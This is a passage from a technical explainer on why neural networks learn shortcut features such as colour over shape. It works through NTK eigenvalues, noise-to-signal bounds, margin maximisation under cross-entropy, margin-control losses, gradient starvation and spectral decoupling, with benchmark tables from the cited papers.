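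The weights $w$ start at zero, so the first step moves them along $b$. With labels of +1 and −1, $b$ contains the class averages, 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for shape, and within-class variance has no effect on this step. Each feature then adds an amount to the output for a typical picture that is proportional to the square of its class average, which is its between-class variance. Colour therefore adds about 2.6 times as much as shape (0.64 to 0.25). By the end of training, the weights are 1.12 for colour and 0.18 for shape, and colour adds about 10 times as much to the output. The ratio grows because colour is also less noisy.

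Networks can learn high-variance features first and still prefer low-variance features, because the two claims refer to different kinds of variance. The features learned fastest have high variance mostly between classes, while the features favoured in the final weights have low variance within each class. A single bright colour per class has both properties, so it has the advantage throughout training. High total variance alone isn't enough. Slant, for example, has no covariance with the label, so its weight stays at zero.

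Making the colour ten times fainter separates the two effects. The final predictions are the same as before, but the between-class variance of colour is now only 0.0064, and the model fits shape first. After 100 steps, it classifies about 99% of pictures correctly even when all the colours are reversed. With full-strength colour, that accuracy is already close to zero at this point. The faint-colour model then slowly shifts its weight from shape to colour. Its accuracy on reversed colours falls to 50% after about 7,300 steps and ends near zero, while its accuracy on the training distribution rises by less than one percentage point.

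### From linear models to wide networks

The *neural tangent kernel* extends this reasoning to neural networks. For two pictures $x$ and $x'$, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one picture changes the output for another. In a linear model that works on pixels, it is the inner product of the two pictures. In the earlier pixel example, two red 3s share 50 inked pixels, a red 3 and a red 7 share 40, and a red 3 and a green 3 share no active channel. A step that raises the output for one red 3 therefore raises it by 50 units for the other red 3 and by 40 for the red 7 but does not change it for the green 3, so the model learns mostly about red.

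As a network gets wider, its kernel changes less during training, and in the limit of infinite width it stays constant. The outputs on the training pictures then follow the same exponential formula as the linear model, with the eigenvectors of the kernel as the principal directions. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs over the training set, such as positive for red pictures and negative for green ones. The network fits the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. Real networks have finite width, so the formula is most accurate early in training.

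Li and colleagues measured how much of the variance in coloured MNIST each feature accounts for. Digits from 0 to 4 formed one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other, and colour agreed with the class in 90% of the pictures. The difference between the two colour averages accounted for 25.43% of the total variance, compared with 16.61% for the difference between the two digit averages.

These figures understate colour's lead. Since 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green, the average low digit and the average high digit also differ in colour, by 0.8 times the full distance. With classes of equal size, this colour difference accounts for 0.8² × 25.43, or about 16.3 of the 16.61 percentage points. Shape contributes less than one point, probably because each class average blurs five different digits together.

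Li and colleagues also prove that the leading directions of a two-layer network's kernel stay close to those of the raw pixels, but their bound is too loose for this dataset. If two training pictures are nearly identical, the bound is informative only when the gap between two successive eigenvalues exceeds almost half the total variance. Their plots are better evidence, because they show that the first two principal components separated the pictures by colour, both in the raw pixels and in the network's gradients before training.

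Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training data form clusters. Cluster $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the data, mean $\mu_k$ and the same variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. The eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_i = \sum_k \pi_k\sigma_k^2 + a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of $\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top$ and measures how far the cluster means spread along direction $i$. The variance inside the clusters adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so only the means determine the order of learning. Pictures that follow the shortcut form the largest clusters, and the directions of those clusters have the largest eigenvalues.

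The variance inside the clusters does affect the final weights. If the cluster means are perpendicular to each other, the squared-error solution gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Suppose the means have length 1, one cluster follows the shortcut and has 45% of the data, and another consists of exceptions and has 5%. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 for the shortcut cluster and 0.83 for the exceptions. With a variance of 0.25, they are 0.64 and 0.17, so greater variance favours the shortcut, as it did in Fisher's discriminant. The formula also covers the faint colour, whose short mean lowers the eigenvalue but can raise the final weight. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the eigenvalues then no longer show which feature ends up with the most influence.

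### Coloured digits, patched digits and three losses

To apply the theory to ordinary networks, Lim and colleagues define the *availability* of a labelling as its overlap with the kernel's eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues. The network can fit a labelling with high availability quickly. They compared the true labels with labels based only on the shortcut.

In coloured MNIST, 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and 5% of the digits from 5 to 9 were red, and the rest had another colour. Patched MNIST used a 3 × 3 patch in the corner instead of red. Half of the test pictures in each class had the shortcut. A two-layer network was trained separately with cross-entropy, squared error, and cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared size of the output. This penalty, a form of *margin control*, stops the network from pushing its outputs ever further from the decision boundary. The table shows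 how far the availability of the shortcut labels exceeded that of the true labels after 1,000 steps.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Cross-entropy with margin control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| Patched MNIST | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The shortcut led under all three losses, and its lead was much larger when it covered the whole digit. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to 7 × 7 also made it more available. A one-pixel patch predicts the label exactly as well as a large one and varies no more within a class, so the increase comes from size alone.

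The effect on accuracy was modest. On coloured MNIST, all three networks classified about 92% of the test pictures correctly, compared with over 98% for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. The three networks' predictions matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels only early in training.

Lim and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin, which the next section discusses, cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. They prove that in a linear network trained with squared error, margin control does not change the ratio of the weights. Under cross-entropy, a very strong penalty moves that ratio towards the squared-error solution, which does not always make the classifier more robust. In the earlier example with 10% exceptions, least squares gave colour about twice as much relative weight as cross-entropy did, so a very strong penalty would make that classifier less robust.

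They also tested networks on photographs, but part of that comparison is circular. They defined each group's shortcut label from what the trained network predicted for most of the test pictures in that group, so it is unsurprising that its predictions matched those labels slightly better than the true ones, at about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds. The availability result is more informative because it does not follow from the definition.

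### The noise-to-signal theorem

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, cover both the early steps and the later weights for a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation function. In their model, each picture is the sum of an intended feature $v_c$, a shortcut $v_s$ and Gaussian noise. The *noise-to-signal ratio* of a feature is the standard deviation of the noise along it divided by its magnitude:

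$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\|v\|}$$

For the features in the first table, this ratio is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for colour and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for shape. The table's last column lists the inverse square of this ratio, which is 64 for colour and 6.25 for shape.

Their first theorem describes the initial steps, in which the network behaves almost like a linear model. Let $n$ be the number of training pictures, $n_c$ the number in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ the numbers of pictures with shortcut $s$ in class $c$ and in the other class. Leaving out small error terms and a factor that both features share, the contributions to the output grow at the rates

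$$\text{intended: } \|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: } \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Consider an example with two classes of equal size, magnitudes of 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for shape, and 5% exceptions for colour. Colour then grows at a rate of 0.64 × 0.45 = 0.29 and shape at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so colour grows 2.3 times as fast. Neither rate depends on the noise, which also did not affect the first step of the linear model.

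The noise-to-signal ratio enters in the second theorem, which applies once the linear approximation has converged. It requires classes of equal size and exceptions whose share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For pictures that follow the shortcut, the contribution of the intended feature to the output is then at most

$$|f(v_c)| \le \sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c} + \text{small terms}$$

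where $R_s$ belongs to the shortcut and $R_c$ to the intended feature. In the worked example of the previous section, the ratios are 0.1 for colour and 0.5 for shape, and the bound is 0.28, when the target output is 1. The exact least-squares solution gives shape a contribution of only 0.04, so the bound is loose, but it is low enough to show that colour dominates. It stops being useful when $R_s$ exceeds about 0.7 times $R_c$.

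Yang and colleagues describe features with a smaller noise-to-signal ratio as simpler to learn. The ratio determines how much is left for the intended feature to explain once the network has fitted the shortcut. By their first theorem, making colour fainter slows learning but leaves the ratio unchanged, so "simpler" cannot mean faster to learn.

### Using early training to find the exceptions

One can use the first theorem to find the exceptions to a shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. Early in training, the network's output for a red 3 moves quickly towards the correct label, while its output for a green 3 moves towards the label of the 7s. The two kinds of 3 therefore form separate groups in the output.

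Yang and colleagues built a method called SPARE on the finding that networks learn features such as colour first. SPARE trains a network for one or two epochs (passes through the training data), then clusters the pictures of each class by the network's output. It chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well they separate. It then trains the network while drawing pictures from small clusters more often and from large clusters less often. This raises the share of exceptions, pictures without their class's usual colour, and so reduces the covariance between colour and label that led the network to learn colour first.

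The table gives worst-group accuracy. The coloured digits had five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of the pictures had their class's colour. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival without group labels in training | SPARE | Best method with group labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.0% | 77.4% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
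| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

Ordinary training averaged 20.1% accuracy on the coloured digits, which is chance level for five classes. The largest gain over rival methods was on UrbanCars. Two of those methods mistook many exceptions for ordinary pictures, so the groups they found were too small and had to be weighted heavily. This weakened the first shortcut but strengthened the second.

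Both steps of SPARE contributed to the results. When Yang and colleagues kept SPARE's groups but replaced its sampling with that of two competing methods, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.6% to 86.2% and 87.6%.

SPARE also revealed a shortcut in a subset of ImageNet where none was known. The network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs on leaves. Retraining raised accuracy on frogs on leaves from 80.8% to 92.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to 95.4%.

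In the benchmark tests, Yang and colleagues used validation pictures with group labels to choose when to cluster, although the theory limits the choice to the first few epochs. SPARE also needs exceptions to the shortcut, because if every 3 is red, the clusters can only reflect differences in handwriting.

### Features with equal variance

In all the cases so far, the shortcut had some advantage in size, noise or number of examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes the advantage in size. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and so has variance 1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 when they differ. The shortcut is the third number, which agrees with the label except in a fraction $\delta$ of cases.

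A linear model cannot learn XOR, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has any covariance with the label on its own. The third number has a covariance of $1-2\delta$, so the first step of gradient descent already favours it. LaBonte and Muthukumar study a two-layer network trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. They prove that if $\delta$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, the network still relies on the shortcut after enough steps to learn XOR from data without the shortcut. Its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions.

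In the first phase, the weights on both features grow exponentially at similar rates. Each step also adds a fixed amount to each weight, and this amount is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large for the shortcut as for XOR, which gives the shortcut a head start. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 100 times as large.

In the second phase, the shortcut slows the growth of XOR directly. Cross-entropy weights each example's gradient by $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ is the *margin*, the output multiplied by the true label. Suppose the shortcut gives ordinary examples a margin of 3 and exceptions a margin of −3. An ordinary example then has a weight of 0.05 and an exception a weight of 0.95. If one example in a thousand is an exception, the exceptions' total weight is still only about a fiftieth of the ordinary examples'. The gradient towards XOR is therefore weak, because the network already classifies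 the ordinary examples correctly and there are so few exceptions.

The shortcut stops growing when the gradients from the two groups cancel, at a margin of $\gamma^\ast=\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. With 10% exceptions this is log 9, or about 2.2, which is what a clear red should add to the log-odds in the earlier example. At this margin, the probability the network assigns based on the shortcut matches how often the shortcut is right, and the network can reduce the remaining error only by learning XOR or memorising examples.

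### Whether the intended feature catches up

With a constant share of exceptions, XOR, the intended feature, can overtake the shortcut later. LaBonte and Muthukumar show this for a single idealised neuron. Starting from the balance point, its weight on XOR grows exponentially at rate $2\delta(1-\delta)\gamma^\ast$ per unit of time, where one unit is $1/\eta$ steps. If that weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the weight on the shortcut after about 13 units with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. A training run may well end before this happens.

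There is no proof yet for whole networks, but simulations with 100 inputs show the same trend. When exceptions were common enough, several neurons switched to XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network split into separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar compare their results with an earlier experimental study, *Complexity Matters* (2024). It found that easier shortcuts delay learning of the intended feature, that networks can learn the two features during overlapping periods, that they keep the shortcut after learning the intended feature, and that separate subnetworks represent the two.

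Li and colleagues found similar subnetworks in coloured MNIST. They froze all but the last layer of a trained network and retrained that layer twice, once to recognise the digit class and once the colour, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three were used for the digit and one for the colour. The network had learned colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later.

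These simulations may make catching up look easier than it usually is. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new examples for every batch, so their network cannot memorise the exceptions. A large network trained repeatedly on the same pictures can memorise the exceptions, and Sagawa and colleagues' results show how much this hurts accuracy on new ones.

The feature a network learns first also doesn't always have the most influence on its final predictions. Lim and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures with the birds made 40% smaller. Most of the training pictures showed landbirds, and the network began by calling everything a landbird. At first it learned the true labels faster than it learned to use the background, but its final predictions were closer to the background. The shortcut isn't always learned first, either. In a task with cats and dogs where fur colour was the shortcut, a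 network trained from scratch relied on fur colour. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal, and the true labels had the higher availability throughout.

Batch size can also affect which feature a network learns. Li and colleagues model training as a game in which each example pulls the network towards either the shortcut or the intended feature, and a pull grows stronger if it reduces that example's loss. Under their assumptions, the shortcut prevails when every step uses the whole dataset, and the intended feature prevails when steps use small batches. This is because each example makes up a larger share of a small batch, so pulls from a minority of examples can noticeably affect the step.

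In an experiment on coloured MNIST, full-batch training and training in batches of 128 both fitted the training data perfectly. The network's gradients separated the pictures by colour after full-batch training, but by digit after training in batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.1% for full-batch training and 98.1% for the smaller batches, but the test pictures had the same link between colour and label as the training pictures, so these figures are weak evidence of how either network would perform with the colours reversed. Unlike training in small batches, adding random noise to the pixels increased the reliance on colour.

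Barsbey and colleagues reported in 2025 that large learning rates also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Large learning rates and small batches both make training noisier, so the two findings may have the same cause.

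## Why the shortcut stays when the intended feature would suffice

In CelebA, hair colour determines the label, so the sitter's gender adds no information once hair colour is known. A network could therefore bring its loss to zero using hair alone. Inverse-variance weighting predicts that it would, because a feature that always matches the label has no within-class variance and should get all the weight. However, networks trained in the ordinary way still use gender. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the large margins that gradient descent produces when it minimises cross-entropy.

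### How cross-entropy enlarges the margin

The margin of a training example, $y f(x)$, grows with the model's confidence in the right label. Doubling a linear classifier's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so margins must be divided by the length of the weights for a fair comparison. The smallest of these normalized margins in the training set is the margin of the classifier as a whole, and it equals the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

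Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove from the exponential tail of the loss that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction on separable data, the result behind the failure of reweighting in large models. An example with a large margin $m$ has a loss of about $e^{-m}$, and its pull on the weights shrinks at the same rate. If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the first pulls about 148 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled in length, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and each step moves the boundary away from them. After $t$ steps, the weights are

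$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the distance to the final direction falls only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold and only halves that distance. Squared error has no such drift, because it reaches its minimum at finite weights.

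The result depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues say that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, changes the limit, but Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam also tends towards large margins. Lyu and Li (2020), cited in *Position* (2026), extended the theorem to deep networks whose output scales with a power of their parameters. They also saw margins on real images keep growing after the training error reached zero.

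A large margin is usually considered an advantage. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why classifiers with more weights than training examples still predict new data well. This argument applies to new data from the training distribution, where the shortcut still works.

### Why an imperfect feature can enlarge the margin

Suppose each picture has a colour score and a shape score. In class +1, ordinary pictures have colour 3 and shape 1, and exceptions have colour −3 and shape 5. The other class has the same scores with the signs reversed, so its margins are identical. Shape has the right sign in every picture, but colour has the wrong sign in the exceptions. The table compares two classifiers whose weights have length 1.

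| Classifier | Margin, ordinary | Margin, exception | Smallest margin | New exception with shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour and shape, 2 : 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

The shape-only classifier leaves the exceptions far from the boundary and the ordinary pictures close to it. Adding colour moves the ordinary pictures further away and the exceptions closer, but the exceptions' shape is clear enough to keep them on the correct side. Weighting colour and shape in the ratio 2 : 3 gives the largest possible margin. With weights of length 4, an ordinary picture has a loss of about 0.018 using shape alone and 0.00005 using both features. Either classifier can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the one that uses colour does so with shorter weights. However, it misclassifies a new picture that has the wrong colour and a shape score of only 1, which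 the shape-only classifier would get right.

The number of exceptions makes no difference here, because the largest margin depends only on the pictures nearest the boundary. The exceptions' clear shape does matter, because if they also had a shape score of 1, any weight on colour would bring them closer to the boundary, and the best weight for colour would be zero.

### The linear perception task

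Puli and colleagues study a task where the intended feature is equally clear in every example, so something else has to make up for the wrong colour. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and a shortcut $z$ agrees with it in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The input is

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

with $B = 10$ and Gaussian noise $\delta$ of variance 1 in each remaining coordinate. The second coordinate is the label itself, so it plays the part of a perfect shape feature. The first is ten times as large, like a bright colour.

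A linear model with 300 inputs, trained on 1,000 examples, classified every training example correctly after 50,000 passes through the data, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of those where the shortcut failed. The model had used the shortcut to classify the training examples that fit it and memorised the exceptions through their noise. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples of the same kind also stayed below 50% accuracy on the test data.

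The theorem states that, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more than the intended feature to the largest-margin classifier, or $Bw_z > w_y$. It holds for large training sets when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise coordinates per exception, and $B$ is large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. Earlier work attributed reliance on the shortcut to models having more parameters than training examples, but the theorem also covers models with fewer parameters than examples if exceptions are rare enough.

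A rough calculation shows where the preference comes from. Let the shortcut contribute $u$ to the margin of an ordinary example and the intended feature $1-u$, so that the margin is 1. An exception then has a margin of $1-2u$, and its noise must supply the missing $2u$. If there are $k$ exceptions and $d$ inputs, and the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, the sum of the squared weights is about

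$$(1-u)^2 + \frac{u^2}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}\,u^2$$

which is smallest at $u = 1/(1 + 1/B^2 + 4k/d)$. With 80 inputs per exception and $B = 10$, the shortcut contributes 0.94 and the intended feature 0.06.

The proof uses more than 80 inputs per exception, whereas the published experiment had about three. At that ratio, the rough formula gives the shortcut only 0.43, and it understates how hard memorising is, because so many noise vectors in so few dimensions interfere with each other. The largest-margin classifier would therefore probably favour the intended feature. The model may instead rely on the shortcut because the shortcut's contribution grew about 80 times as fast early in training, and the model approaches its final direction slowly. The theorem and the experiment support the same conclusion, but the experiment is weak evidence for the theorem's mechanism.

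Weight decay did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 inputs, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties made it lower than with no penalty. Puli and colleagues explain that the large shortcut needs only a small weight, so a tight limit on the weights favours it.

### Losses that control the margin

A model can use the perfect feature to give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that in the linear task with fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with equal margins can use only that feature. The shortcut raises some margins and lowers others, and there are too few noise inputs to cancel the difference for every example.

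They therefore propose *margin-control* losses, which fall as the margin grows up to some point and then rise. A model that passes this point on ordinary examples gains by reducing their margins, and one way is to use the shortcut less. There are four versions:

- The damped loss feeds cross-entropy the margin multiplied by $1-\sigma(m/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ sets the scale. This product peaks when the margin is about $1.28\,T$. (The paper gives $0.278\,T$, which is the height of the peak.)
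- The stitched loss equals cross-entropy up to a threshold $u$ and is its mirror image beyond it.
- The log penalty adds $\lambda\log(1+|f(x)|^2)$ to cross-entropy.
- The squared penalty adds $\lambda|f(x)|^2$, and is the same as spectral decoupling, an earlier method described below.

All four brought the linear model and the two-layer network to perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

Puli and colleagues then trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. They compared their losses with two methods that first train an ordinary network to guess which examples are exceptions to the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives the suspected exceptions more weight in a second round of training. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains a second network to represent examples of the same class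 similarly, whether or not they follow the shortcut. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, then with settings chosen using only class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
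| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Squared penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

The advantage over JTT and CNC is clearest without group labels. This is also the more realistic case, since a designer who could label the groups would already know the shortcut. However, each figure averages only two runs, and the ranking of the methods changes between datasets. For instance, CNC beats ordinary training by eight points on CelebA but does worse than it on Waterbirds. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) argues that similar benchmarks should agree if they measure the same thing, and that not all common ones are valid.

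Tuning the learning rate and weight decay alone changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 for both ordinary examples and exceptions. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and large weight decay together make training too unstable for the margins to grow, which has the same effect as margin control.

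### Gradient starvation

The squared penalty comes from *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), which explains it differently. The explanation builds on the effect that slowed the growth of XOR. Once colour has given a red 3 a large margin, the picture barely changes the weights, although its shape is as informative as before. *Gradient starvation* is this weakening of the training signal for one feature because another feature has already lowered the loss.

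Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect with two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When a straight line could not separate the classes, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift, a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

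Their theorem concerns wide networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. A feature is a principal direction of the network's gradients, after multiplying by the labels, and its strength is the corresponding singular value $s$. If two features overlap slightly and the first is stronger, the final response $z_2^\ast$ to the second falls as the first gets stronger:

$$\frac{dz_2^\ast}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

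The theorem describes the end of training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking from step to step, which is what the name suggests. The proof also assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, so different examples must be nearly perpendicular. A colour shared by thousands of pictures breaks this assumption. In the linear perception task, two examples with the same label and shortcut have an inner product of about 101. Puli and colleagues therefore conclude that the theorem does not apply there, although the penalty works.

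Exceptions to the shortcut limit gradient starvation because their gradients stay nearly at full strength, as in the XOR model. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) includes a similar analysis, in which the gradients from correctly classified ordinary examples vanish for both the shortcut and the intended feature.

### What spectral decoupling changes

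*Spectral decoupling* replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs:

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$$

With weight decay, the equation for each example's pull $\alpha_i$ contains the strengths of all the features, so a strong feature affects how much the others contribute. With the penalty on the outputs, the strengths cancel:

$$\dot\alpha_i = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

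Every example now follows the same equation and ends at the same margin, which for $\lambda = 0.1$ is about 1.6, or a probability of 0.84 for the right label. The theory of gradient starvation therefore leads to the equal margins that Puli and colleagues recommend for other reasons. The method also limits confidence, which relates it to the confidence penalty.

On environment-coloured MNIST, ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test environment. Training with the spectral decoupling penalty reached 70.0% and 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale digits, but the network still learned colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks were right 9.4% of the time, but the one trained with the penalty was much less confident. The shape of a digit, when present, could therefore outweigh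 its colour.

The paper cautions that the settings behind these figures were tuned on the test environment. A network with 70.0% training accuracy would also look like a failure to anyone who saw only the training data, where colour alone reaches about 85%. Shape is not a perfect predictor in this dataset either.

On CelebA, a variant of spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant pulled the network's outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero, with separate settings for each class. When Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison, the penalised network's worst-group accuracy was similar, at 81.4%, but ordinary training reached 72.8%. The gain fell from 43 points to 9, mainly because the baseline was better.

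### Where the margin account stops

Large margins cannot be the whole cause, because Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts persist under squared error and margin control. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Equal margins require $3a+b = -3a+5b$ for weights $a$ on colour and $b$ on shape, so $a : b$ is again 2 : 3. Squared error gives the same ratio, because weights in this ratio can fit every label exactly. All three losses therefore lead to the same classifier, which uses colour.

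Unlike in the linear perception task, shape now varies within the class, from 1 to 5. A linear model that uses shape alone cannot give 1 and 5 the same margin, so colour helps to even out the margins. A nonlinear network could map every positive shape score to the same output and would then not need colour, but it would have to learn that mapping first. In the linear perception task, where the intended feature does not vary, squared error has a unique solution that ignores the shortcut, as long as there are more examples than inputs. This is consistent with the analysis by Lim and colleagues. In their simulations with four clusters, the relative size of the clusters affected the decision boundary only when the variance inside them was large.

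The results on photographs are harder to reconcile. On Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues saw about the same average test accuracy under all three losses, whereas Puli and colleagues gained almost ten points in worst-group accuracy from the squared penalty. Lim and colleagues also fixed the penalty strength at 0.1, while Puli and colleagues tuned it separately for each class.

The margin account therefore explains why cross-entropy can favour a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the class perfectly and is equally clear in every picture. Squared error with enough data would not favour the shortcut in that case. When the intended feature varies within a class, its variance favours using the shortcut under any of these losses.

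Margin control also needs some training pictures whose colour does not match their label. If every 3 is red and every 7 is green, colour, shape or any mixture of the two can give all pictures the same margin. The choice then depends on the size of the weights. With colour at ±10 and shape at ±1, the shortest weight vector gives colour 10 times the weight of shape, so colour contributes 100 times as much to the output. The classifier is then wrong on every picture when the colours are reversed.

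## Low variance compared with simplicity

A single colour per class varies little within the class and is easy for a network to compute from the pixels. Either property could explain why networks rely on it. Separating the two explanations requires features that have only one of the properties. A colour with strong random jitter is easy to compute but noisy, while a fixed, intricate pattern, such as a barcode in the margin, is free of noise but hard to compute. Given both features, a network should rely on the barcode if low variance is the cause and on the jittered colour if simplicity is.

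The noise in a feature depends on how a network computes it. The earlier tables gave shape a fixed variance, but a crude shape score is noisier than an elaborate one. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2024) measured the difference on MNIST. A linear model told two colours apart without error, but it told low digits (0 to 4) from high ones with only 86.6% accuracy. A nonlinear network reached 96.7% on the digits. Shape therefore needs a more complex model than colour does to become almost noise-free.

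### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which several cues each predicted the class perfectly. They used dSprites, a collection of small images of geometric figures on a black background, and added colour. The cues were colour, shape, scale and orientation, so one class might contain only small red squares within a certain range of angles. The figure's position varied at random.

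The test images contained every combination of the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. Scimeca and colleagues measured how often the network's answer matched each cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

A fully connected network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, both came close to this extreme. A 20-layer convolutional network also relied most on colour, but it made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The rankings were consistent across ten runs with different starting weights. When the experimenters left colour out of the set of cues, scale became the dominant cue.

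Low variance cannot explain why colour came before scale and shape, since all three cues had only one value per class. Each class covered a range of orientations, however, so noise may have contributed to orientation coming last.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which here means labelling the images by one cue. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so they looked for the smallest version of the convolutional network that could fit the labels with less than 1% training error.

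| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Even the largest network they tried could not fit the orientation labels. The order is the same as the convolutional network's order of preference.

To connect complexity with preference, the paper draws on earlier theory about random weights. If one draws a network's weights at random, the probability of obtaining a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ has an approximate upper bound that falls exponentially:

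$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

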